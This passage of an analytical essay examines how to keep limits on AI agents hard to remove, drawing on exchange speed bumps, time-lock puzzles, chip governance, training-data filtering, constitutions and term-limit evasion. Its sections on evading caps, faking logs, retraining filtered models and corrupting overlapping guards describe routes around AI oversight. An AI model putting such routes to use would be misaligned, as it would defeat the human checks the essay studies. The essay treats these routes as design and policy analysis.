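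The strongest reasons concern inspection. IEX owns the coil, and a technician could presumably disconnect it in an afternoon, so the cable makes the delay only slightly harder to remove openly but much harder to remove secretly. This matters where rivals keep their limits only as long as everyone else does. Ohm and Frankle also imagine the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates exchanges, keeping such coils in a room it controls. IEX would then need the SEC's help to disconnect the cable.

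Cable is useful only for very short delays. Light travels through it at about 200,000 kilometres a second. The director's cap spaces the agent's files 36 seconds apart, and a delay that long would take 7.2 million kilometres of cable, nearly nineteen times the distance to the Moon. Even that much cable would only delay each file, not limit how many get through, because the agent could send a million files into it one after another without waiting for the first to come out.

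For privacy, Ohm and Frankle propose much longer delays. A facial recognition service might have to wait an hour before returning a result, so that a predator at a playground couldn't use it to win a child's trust. They call this putting the server on Mars, but in practice software would probably impose the delay, without most of the advantages of cable.

### The exchange that dropped its delay

NYSE had opposed IEX's application to become an exchange, objecting in particular to the delay. But in January 2017 NYSE's sister exchange, now called NYSE American, proposed a delay of the same length to compete with IEX. NYSE American used software to create its delay, and when other firms asked whether this would make it less consistent, the exchange replied that hardware delays can vary too. The SEC approved the plan on 16 May. Trading under it began on 24 July, according to Markets Media's *NYSE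 American Debuts Speed Bump* (2017).

The delay lasted a little over two years. On 1 November 2019, NYSE announced that it would remove the delay, citing a decline in market quality (NYSE, 2019). The exchange's share of trading in stocks listed on NYSE American had fallen from 12.1 to 11.5 per cent. The average gap between its buying and selling prices had widened from about 2.1 to 2.9 per cent of the price, and the number of shares on offer at the best price had fallen by more than half. The delay had not led any company to show interest in listing there.

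These figures show that the delay failed to attract business, which was its purpose. They don't show that the delay caused the damage, because NYSE American had also moved from a trading floor to a fully electronic system in 2017 and withdrawn some order types. NYSE evidently thought the change of system mattered, since it planned to bring back human market makers as well as remove the delay.

The SEC had some control over removing the delay. According to its *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE MKT LLC; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2017), NYSE American would have to file a rule change before altering the delay's length, a condition it copied from IEX's rules. Adopting the delay had taken 109 days from filing to approval. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE American LLC; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2019), removing it needed no prior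 approval. NYSE American filed on 4 November, and NYSE planned to switch the delay off two weeks later, on 18 November. The SEC waived the usual 30-day wait but kept the power to suspend the change within 60 days.

Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reports that IEX still uses the coil to delay share trades. It also reports that in May 2026 an appeals court rejected a challenge by the trading firm Citadel Securities to the SEC's approval of a 350-microsecond delay for IEX's new options exchange. According to OCC (2026), which clears options trades, the new exchange opened on 2 October, and IEX handled more than 4 per cent of all US share trading in the third quarter.

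IEX and NYSE American had different motives, which may help explain why IEX kept its cable delay and NYSE American dropped its software delay. The delay is IEX's main selling point. NYSE American belonged to a group whose other exchanges had no such delay, and its customers didn't seem to want one. IEX would probably have kept a software delay too, and NYSE American could have removed a cable delay by unplugging the coil.

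### Time-lock puzzles

A calculation can impose a limit that even its creator can't get around. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, looked for a way to encrypt a message so that nobody, including the sender, could read it until a certain time had passed. Their proposed uses included sealed auction bids and a diary that stays private for fifty years.

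Their puzzle relies on *repeated squaring*. In a toy version, the creator picks two secret prime numbers, 11 and 23, and multiplies them to get 253. The solver starts with 2, squares it, divides by 253 and keeps the remainder, then does the same to the result. Ten rounds give

2 → 4 → 16 → 3 → 9 → 81 → 236 → 36 → 31 → 202 → 71.

If the secret is 100, the creator adds 71 to it and publishes the result, 171, along with the starting number, the modulus 253 and the number of squarings. The solver does the ten squarings to get 71, then subtracts it from 171 to recover 100.

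When a task consists of squaring a number over and over, each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one. Running more copies of an agent therefore barely speeds up the task, although it does get around a limit that applies to each copy separately.

The creator can make the puzzle quickly because the two primes provide a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows the primes can calculate (11 − 1) × (23 − 1) = 220 and replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 220, which is 144. Dividing 2¹⁴⁴ by 253 leaves the same remainder as dividing 2¹⁰²⁴ by 253, which is 71. The shortcut saves little work here, but it replaces a trillion squarings with fewer than a hundred multiplications. After erasing the primes, even the creator has to do all the squarings. Anyone can find the factors of 253, so a real puzzle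 uses primes so large that finding them would take far longer than the squaring.

The director could use such a puzzle as a commitment device. If only one password can raise the agent's cap, the director could lock that password in a puzzle that takes a week to solve, then destroy every other copy. Raising the cap would then take a week of computing, during which colleagues could object. But a hospital that urgently needed the files would also have to wait. The puzzle would not cause any delay if a second administrator could change the cap without the password.

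The puzzle fixes the number of steps, but not how long they take. In 1999 Rivest published one that needed about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reports that Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer, solved it 15 years early on an ordinary computer processor. Fabrot's computation took three years and three months, according to Rivest (2019), *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*. A team using specially programmed hardware took two months.

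Nobody found a way to skip the squarings, but each one took much less time than Rivest had predicted. The second team's equipment was about twenty times as fast as Fabrot's, so a puzzle that delays a well-equipped laboratory for a week could delay an ordinary office for nearly five months. The delay also starts only when somebody begins computing. If nobody works on a ten-year puzzle for five years, solving it will still take about ten more. Rivest and colleagues thought the method was best suited to delays of less than a month.

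### Proving that a delay took place

A *verifiable delay function* takes a set number of steps to compute, which must be done one after another, but anyone can check the answer quickly. MIT CSAIL describes the 1999 puzzle as an example, though the usual definition requires a quick public check, and in the original design only someone who knew the primes had a shortcut.

The cryptographer Benjamin Wesolowski published one such check in 2018. Suppose a solver claims to have squared 2 ten times in the toy puzzle and reached 71. The checker replies with a randomly chosen prime, say 7. Dividing 1,024 by 7 gives 146 with a remainder of 2, so the solver divides 2¹⁴⁶ by 253 and sends the remainder, 31. The checker then calculates 31⁷ × 2², which also leaves 71 when divided by 253, and accepts the claim. The checker never repeats the ten squarings, and the check would take only slightly longer if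 there were a trillion of them. Real systems use enormous numbers, so a solver who skipped the work would have almost no chance of passing.

A records office could require each file an agent submits to come with proof of about 36 seconds' computation. An auditor could check the proofs years later without trusting the office's clocks or logs. However, a thousand agents could compute their proofs at the same time and submit a thousand files every 36 seconds. To limit the total, the office has to require each calculation to start from the previous answer and accept only one such chain.

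The function guarantees that somebody did the steps in order, but it doesn't force anyone to require them, and the director can set the records system to stop requiring them. A plain timer would use far less electricity, so the extra computing is justified only when outsiders have a reason to doubt the timer.

### Limits in AI chips

Phones already use chips to enforce delays. According to the Apple guide that Ohm and Frankle cite, an iPhone imposes no wait after the first four wrong passcodes, then a wait of one minute after the fifth, five minutes after the sixth, fifteen minutes after each of the seventh and eighth, and one hour after the ninth. Nine wrong guesses therefore lead to at least 96 minutes of waiting. A separate chip enforces the waits, and restarting the phone during a wait starts that wait again.

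The owner can't switch off this limit, but Apple may be able to. In 2016 the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software that would disable the passcode delays on a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone with outside help. That phone was an older model without the separate chip, but the order shows that when a device accepts only its maker's software, a government can try to force the maker to remove a limit.

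Several researchers have proposed similar limits for the chips that train and run AI models. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales et al., 2024), a RAND working paper, describes two. One would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a fixed group of other chips. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, so the owner could still run smaller jobs but would find it hard to combine enough chips to train the largest models. The other is an expiring licence. The chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until it received a new licence with a digital signature only the issuer could produce, so this design, like OpenAI's Control Room, becomes stricter if everyone neglects it.

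After the US restricted exports of fast AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia made versions for Chinese customers with slower connections between chips, to stay below the rule's speed limit. Its H800 could exchange 400 gigabytes a second with other chips, compared with 900 for the standard H100. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, with software that made careful use of the slower connections. The cap made training harder, but it didn't keep DeepSeek from building a leading model. By the time V3 was released, the US government had already rewritten the rule, in October 2023, to cover the H800.

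Expiring licences have met more resistance. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, including remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features, and in August its security chief wrote that they should never have kill switches. In December, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that could show which country a chip was in, but customers would choose whether to install it. Locating a chip doesn't slow it down, so the software was a much weaker measure than either of RAND's proposals.

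A company or government with the only signing key for the licences could exempt a favoured customer, or shut down a hospital's computers along with everyone else's. Rivest and colleagues faced a similar problem in their second design for delayed messages, which relies on trusted agents instead of puzzles. These are people or devices that release secrets on a schedule, not AI agents. The design splits the key among several agents so that some minimum number must cooperate to use it.

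The minimum involves a trade-off. Suppose five bodies each hold part of a licensing key. Each has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt and a separate 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when somebody needs a legitimate licence.

| Bodies needed to issue a licence | Chance that corrupt bodies can issue one | Chance that nobody can issue a legitimate one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
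| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three of five looks best if the two failures are equally bad and the bodies fail independently. A shared shock, such as government pressure on all five, would make the first failure much more likely.

Any such scheme also has to deal with the chips that people already own. Suppose the world's total AI computing capacity doubles every year, and chips with the new limit take three years to reach the market. By then there will be eight times as much unlimited capacity as today. If every chip sold from that point has the limit and no older chips wear out, all of that unlimited capacity will still exist after another three years, though it will be only an eighth of the total. A software update could add limits to some older chips, but only if the owners installed it.

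Limits on agents built into chips are also crude, because a chip can count calculations but can't easily distinguish those for the director's million files from those for a weather forecast.

### Limits trained into a model

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests after it has learned the relevant facts. This works reasonably well while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can train the model further and so gains control over its limits.

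*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a limit would last longer if the model never learned the relevant facts. The researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

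The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the filtered models. Existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps of such retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject. By the researchers' measure, this was more than ten times better than existing methods.

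Of these limits, missing knowledge comes closest to intrinsic friction. The knowledge stays missing from a published model without maintenance, even if the developer goes out of business. People who want it back have to add it themselves.

Still, 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the roughly 550 billion on which the models were originally trained, so the result doesn't show how they would hold up against someone with a developer's resources. The models were also small, and the tests used questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge rather than measuring what someone could do with it. Most seriously, a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. Agents rely on such tools, so the protection may be weakest for them.

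Filtering training data also can't replace most of the limits that people bring to an institution. A developer can leave out facts about a pathogen, but can't make a model as slow as a clerk by removing documents. A user can also switch to another model if the first lacks information they want.

### Whether the power disappears or moves

| Limit | Effect on the power to remove it | Who can still remove or avoid it |
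|---|---|---|
| IEX's coil | Stays where it was, but becomes harder to use secretly | IEX, after a filing with the SEC |
| Time-lock puzzle | Disappears for the locked secret, once the primes and all copies are gone | Nobody, though faster machines shorten the wait |
| Verifiable delay function | Moves to whoever checks the proofs | The operator of the system that demands them |
| Cap on a chip's connections | Moves from the chip's owner to its maker | The maker, in its next design |
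| Expiring chip licence | Moves to whoever holds the signing key | The key's holder or holders |
| Filtered training data | Partly disappears for that copy of the model | The developer, by training another model, and users who supply the facts or switch models |

Only the time-lock puzzle completely removes a holder's power to lift the limit, and only for one secret at a time. Filtering removes some of the developer's power over a model it has already published, but none over the next one. With the other devices, somebody can still lift the limit. This can be an improvement, because the new holder may have less reason to lift it than the old one. A chip maker, for example, doesn't share the director's hurry to finish a million files, but it wants to sell chips and would probably listen if enough directors complained.

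## Limits held by law and divided authority

The chip maker and the director both gain when agents run faster, so giving the chip maker control of the cap achieves little. The cap might last longer if several people with different interests shared control and none could lift it alone. Constitutions divide power over governments in this way, and there are two centuries of records on how well it works.

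### Binding others

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Many writers have compared constitutions to these ropes, as a way for a nation to protect itself from its own future mistakes.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) moved away from the view that constitutions are mainly about self-binding, after the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that political actors only want to bind others, never themselves. Elster thinks Seip's claim is too stark, but closer to the truth. He points out that even Ulysses constrained other people, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

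If Elster is right, Hobbes's argument about the self-bound sovereign is less of a problem for constitutions than it seems. If a parliament binds a king and the king can veto parliament's laws, neither can remove its own limits alone. Likewise, a cap that a regulator sets for the director's office lasts as long as the regulator wants it and can enforce it, even if the director changes their mind.

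The ropes also depended on the crew refusing to untie Ulysses when he ordered them to. *Ulysses Unbound* quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who compared Ulysses to kings who tell their judges to uphold the law even against the king's own commands. Such a king can bind himself only because other people will later refuse to obey him. A crew of AI agents that always followed the captain's latest order would have untied Ulysses. A developer could train agents to refuse such orders, but then the developer would control that limit.

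### Why the powerful obey paper rules

Dividing authority on paper doesn't explain why anyone respects the division. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president would obey a constitutional rule that blocked something most voters wanted. James Madison, one of the US Constitution's main designers, worried that written rights would be mere "parchment barriers". Lawyers usually answer that courts will enforce the rules, but judges have no army, so this doesn't explain why anyone obeys the judges.

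When the Federalist Party lost power in 1801, it tried to preserve its influence through the courts. Thomas Jefferson's party repealed the Federalists' Judiciary Act, began impeaching Federalist judges and intimidated the Supreme Court into submission.

Governments often try to make a policy last by handing it to an independent body, such as a central bank. Levinson argues that this works only if the body keeps its founders' goals and the arrangement that gives it power is hard to undo. An AI regulator that depended on fees from the firms it supervised might fail the first condition, and one that a minister could dissolve would fail the second.

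Levinson finds that scholars have often assumed the second condition, and he collects several explanations of how it could hold. One is coordination, where people may put up with a rule they dislike because fighting over a new one would be worse. This is one reason losing parties accept election results. Parties that expect to alternate in power may also leave the courts alone, because each will want the courts' protection when it is out of office. Over time, people build careers and organisations around a rule and would lose that investment if it changed. Finally, some rules give people a strong reason to keep them, as tax relief on mortgage interest did for American homeowners.

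These forces could protect limits on AI agents too. If banks' systems rejected payments from any agent that sent more than ten a minute, a bank that lifted its own cap would gain nothing until the others changed their systems. If a law required outside audits of such caps, the audit firms would probably lobby against its repeal.

The same forces can also make it hard to restore a limit once it is gone. Levinson notes that airline deregulation left the industry less united and so less able to bring the old system back. After running agents without a cap for five years, an office would have promised its customers faster service and let most of its clerks go, so restoring the cap would cost far more than keeping it would have.

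All these explanations appeal to interests. Chafetz, in a reply to Levinson, argues that some people obey a constitution because they feel a moral obligation to accept the community's decisions. If so, a rule's strength depends partly on the officials who carry it out, and replacing them with AI agents could weaken the rule even if its text stays the same.

### Who guards the guards

Any enforced limit needs an enforcer, who may need watching too. The economist Leonid Hurwicz made this the subject of his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). Some economists had argued that certain rules need no enforcement because they lead to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. Hurwicz replied that this reasoning covers only legal moves. A firm may lose by openly lifting its cap and paying the fine, but gain by lifting it secretly and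 faking the logs. Somebody then has to check the logs, somebody else has to check the checker, and so on without end.

Hurwicz thought there were several ways to stop this regress. Some limits need no guard, such as the spikes at a car park exit that slash the tyres of anyone leaving the wrong way. Others are upheld by "intervenors", his term for honest people with the power or standing to restrain others. Voters can dismiss a supervisor who tolerates corruption. Self-interest can also help, as in his example of senior officials who set up a sting against a bribe-taking agency, probably to advance their own careers.

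He also imagined a circle of three guards. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. For example, suppose each guard can take a bribe worth 3, and a guard who is caught loses 10. An honest watcher catches a corrupt guard half the time, while a corrupt watcher never reports anybody. A guard with an honest watcher refuses the bribe, since taking it would gain 3 but lose 5 on average, while a guard with a corrupt watcher takes it.

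If the guards stand in a line, nobody watches the last one, so that guard takes the bribe. The next guard then has a corrupt watcher and takes it too, and the corruption spreads all the way to the treasure. A circle has no last guard, so if all three start out honest, none of them has a reason to change. The same is true if all three start out corrupt, so a circle may be better at preserving honesty than at creating it. Hurwicz accepted that a normally law-abiding person may not benefit from obeying the law when everyone else is breaking it.

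An auditor could check how the director's office handles the agent's cap, a regulator could check the auditor, and the office could report a corrupt regulator to the legislature. Three AI agents watching one another would provide weaker oversight if one administrator could change the instructions of all three.

### How long constitutions last

Most constitutions don't last long. The University of Illinois' *Well Constituted Constitutions* (2007) reports an average age of only 16 years, based on a project covering some 760 constitutions since the US Constitution took effect. The typical African constitution lasted about 10 years, and Latin American constitutions averaged 12.4.

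The project led to the book *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009). According to the publisher's description, only half of constitutions last more than nine years. The University of Illinois's Cline Center describes the book in similar words but gives the figure as nineteen. One figure may be a misprint, or the difference may come from how constitutions still in force were treated. At a steady rate, a half-life of nine years would mean that 7.4 per cent of constitutions end each year, and nineteen years would mean 3.6 per cent. The real rate isn't steady, because many constitutions fail young.

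By either figure, constitutions last longer than most of the corporate limits discussed so far. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. At the steady rates above, between 8 and 17 per cent of constitutions would end in that time.

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007), an earlier paper by the same researchers, treats ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions and finds that wars and other crises destabilise them. A crisis can affect every holder at once, and such a shared shock makes even a requirement for unanimous consent unreliable. The paper also finds that constitutions are more likely to survive if the public ratifies them, and less stable if a country adopts them under foreign occupation.

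### Mortality and term limits

Death and term limits both restrict how long a ruler can hold office, the first by nature and the second by rule. History offers few more direct comparisons of natural and imposed limits.

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers 234 presidential terms in 106 countries that were due to expire between 2000 and August 2018. It records 60 attempts to evade term limits, 40 of them successful. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their term tried to stay in power. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did.

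| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Writing a new constitution and restarting the count | 5 | 5 |
| Having courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president could control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

If a third of presidents try to stay past their term limit and two-thirds of those succeed, about 22 per cent get past it. Death is clearly the more robust limit, since it has stopped every ruler eventually, but the term limit may still protect people better. Suppose a president takes office at 45, would otherwise rule until dying at 85, and faces a limit of ten years. If the limit holds 78 per cent of the time and otherwise fails completely, the average time in office is 0.78 × 10 + 0.22 × 40, or 16.6 years, compared with 40 without the limit. The true gap is smaller, because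 many presidents would lose an election or be overthrown long before they turned 85.

Death can also be a weaker limit on power when a substitute takes over. Omar Bongo ruled Gabon for more than forty years until he died in 2009, and his son then held the presidency until a coup in 2023. An AI agent doesn't age, so any limit on how long it serves has to be imposed.

Every president in the survey used constitutional procedures rather than simply ignoring the constitution, so requiring many people to consent does not guarantee that a limit will hold. Rwanda required a three-quarters majority in both chambers of parliament and a referendum to change its presidential term limit. In 2015, President Paul Kagame's supporters won both parliamentary votes and the referendum, which passed with more than 98 per cent of the vote, and he became eligible to stay in office until 2034. On paper, each chamber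 and the voters could separately have blocked the change, but all of them approved it.

Courts seldom stopped presidents from staying in office past their term limits. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court to do so, when it prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term, while Niger's court tried and failed. Courts helped the president stay in 30 per cent of the successful attempts.

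Popular resistance stopped far more attempts to get around term limits, usually when a broad coalition of groups such as parties, unions, students and clergy opposed an amendment. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their national legislatures. In Zambia, President Frederick Chiluba dropped his amendment the day before it was due to go to parliament because he realised it might be defeated. These term limits lasted because many people were willing to defend them, so the imposed limit depended on people's ability to refuse the change.

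Four of six attempts to install a controllable successor failed, possibly because a successor who holds the office can start making his own decisions. Vladimir Putin succeeded in doing this with Dmitry Medvedev.

Presidents also seem to ask for as much as they can get. Sixteen of the 40 amendments would have abolished the term limit, and all sixteen passed. That leaves 24 more modest amendments, of which only nine passed. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that only very powerful presidents try to abolish a limit outright, so the difference doesn't mean that bold requests are easier to win.

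### Laws and agreements on AI

Törnberg applies the political economist Elinor Ostrom's three levels of rules to limits on AI agents. An operational rule governs everyday behaviour, such as the cap of a hundred files an hour. A collective-choice rule determines who may change the cap and how, and a constitutional rule determines who may change that procedure. An office can therefore make the cap easy to adjust but the procedure hard to change. Törnberg also proposes recording the reasons for each decision and letting people appeal to someone independent.

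A statute can set all of these limits. In the United States, repealing one normally takes a majority in both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, which is much harder than editing a configuration file. But a later Congress can still repeal the statute, and a government can stop enforcing it without repealing it. A legislature can also delay a limit before it takes effect, as the EU did with its rules for high-risk AI.

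Two American proposals differ sharply on enforcement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Developers could go ahead unless the government won in court, so delay would favour them, whereas under the Sanders and Casar bill it would favour the ban. Neither proposal had become law by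 early December.

International commitments are weaker so far. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, among them France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Levinson notes that rivals can sustain cooperation only when its terms are clear enough for them to recognise a breach. The Call's terms are so loose that a signatory could abandon much of what it promised without formally withdrawing.

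The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would pursue a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its 2027 G20 presidency. The Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It is still a proposal, so governments have yet to negotiate how to enforce it or how a member could leave. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so domestic limits may have to wait for the Compact.

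The rules for leaving an agreement could matter as much as the penalties. In the earlier example of five competing firms, the first to lift its cap gained 1 unit in the first year, then lost 10 a year once its rivals followed. If an agreement required a year's public notice, and the other firms could lift their caps on the same day as the one leaving, that firm would lose its year of advantage and go straight from 0 to −10. Notice wouldn't prevent secret cheating, so the agreement would still need inspections. It also wouldn't stop a party that is willing to accept the consequences of leaving. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

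### The case for adjustable limits

The strongest objection to a limit that nobody can remove is that nobody can correct it. Whoever set a cap of a hundred files an hour may have chosen badly, or the work may change. If a hospital had to check 30,000 patients' records for a contaminated drug, the search would take 300 hours under that cap, or twelve and a half days.

Jefferson wanted constitutions to expire often so that the dead would not rule the living. In *The Philosophy of Amendment*, Lepore (2024) argues that the US Constitution, by contrast, has been effectively impossible to amend since 1971 because of political polarisation and the rise of originalism, the view that judges should follow the Constitution's original meaning. The one later amendment, ratified in 1992, was proposed in 1789. Rules that suited the country in 1971 may therefore survive long after most people want to change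 them.

Human limits also slow useful and harmful work alike. A tired clerk searches for poisoned patients as slowly as for political enemies, and nobody can change that in an emergency. Imposed limits can be more selective. Suppose that 2 per cent of the director's million files are due for deletion and the agent only has to read the rest. A cap of a hundred files an hour on everything makes the job last about 417 days. The same cap on deletions alone lets the reading finish overnight and spreads the 20,000 deletions over a little more than eight days. People still have as much time to stop a bad deletion but much less to stop a harmful search, so this works only if reading the files is safe.

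Frischmann and Benesch describe a legal model for limits that apply selectively. American law allows restrictions on the time, place and manner of speech, such as requiring a permit for a march or banning megaphones in the middle of the night but not at noon. Likewise, an office could apply its strictest cap on AI agents at night and at weekends, when no supervisor is on duty.

Frischmann and Benesch also suggest questions that test whether people understand the consequences of what they are about to do. An approval step could require the reviewer to state how many files an order would delete and whether anyone could restore them. That would make silent approval harder, unless the reviewer had an agent to answer the questions.

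Their main concern is the First Amendment, the free speech protection that American courts have often used to strike down regulation. They argue that friction which applies regardless of content should face a less demanding test in court. A law that delayed all automated posts by a minute would therefore be more likely to survive than one that delayed only political posts. An imposed limit can be selective, but the law restricts what it can single out. Courts also hold any limit that a legislature imposes, since they can strike it down.

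The weakness of adjustable limits is that people can change them for a director in a hurry as well as for a hospital. A cap that anyone can lift at once provides little of the margin of error that Sornette and colleagues attribute to the old frictions. But a permanent cap may itself be a mistake that needs correcting.

### Slow removal, expiry dates and public notice

One compromise is to let people remove a limit, but only slowly. An office might let cuts to its cap take effect immediately but make every increase wait thirty days, so an overly cautious cut would be slow to reverse. The waiting period should be hard to waive. The SEC waived the usual thirty-day wait when NYSE American dropped its trading delay.

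A waiting period can also stop officials from benefiting immediately from their own decisions. The Twenty-seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1992, delays any change in Congress's pay until after the next election to the House of Representatives. A similar rule for term limits would let a president extend the limit only for later presidents. Of the 60 attempts that Versteeg and colleagues found, 54 were meant to benefit the sitting president, so the rule would have removed the most obvious motive for those attempts. A powerful president might try to abolish the rule first.

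An expiry date can weaken or strengthen a limit, depending on whether it applies to the limit itself or to exemptions from it. Suppose that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that supporters of a limit control the legislature, a 20 per cent chance that opponents do, and a 60 per cent chance of deadlock. A limit that stays until it is repealed has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one year and a 51 per cent chance of surviving three. If the legislature must renew the limit each year, those chances fall to 20 per cent and 0.8 per cent. When a limit protects against serious harm, it is usually safer to put the expiry date on exemptions, so that deadlock restores the limit.

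A hospital, for example, might lift the cap for one day. A time limit alone would allow too much, since an agent running at the developer's highest standard rate could process a million short files in about four hours. The exemption should also be limited to reading the 30,000 records the hospital needs.

Public notice makes it more likely that somebody objects in time. Versteeg and colleagues point out that a constitutional amendment is highly visible and gives opponents something to organise around. In their data, 15 of 40 amendments failed, compared with 5 of 20 attempts by other methods. Presidents choose the method that suits them, so visibility may not explain the difference. Notice also achieves little if the people who object have no power. A public log of every change to the agent's cap would be most useful if a regulator, or the people named in the files, could challenge an increase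 before it took effect.

A limit that is easier to adjust isn't always less robust. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton count flexibility, the capacity to adapt over time, among the features that help constitutions survive. Dixon and Landau (2020) make a similar argument about presidential term limits in *Constitutional End Games*. A would-be authoritarian is more likely to accept a limit that forces only a temporary exit, because returning to power later remains possible. Other political forces can grow stronger in the meantime. Dixon and Landau therefore doubt that the American rule, which bars a president from being elected again after two terms, is the best model for protecting democracy. Similarly, a director who can lift the agent's cap for a day, with a good reason and a public record, may have less need to remove it altogether.
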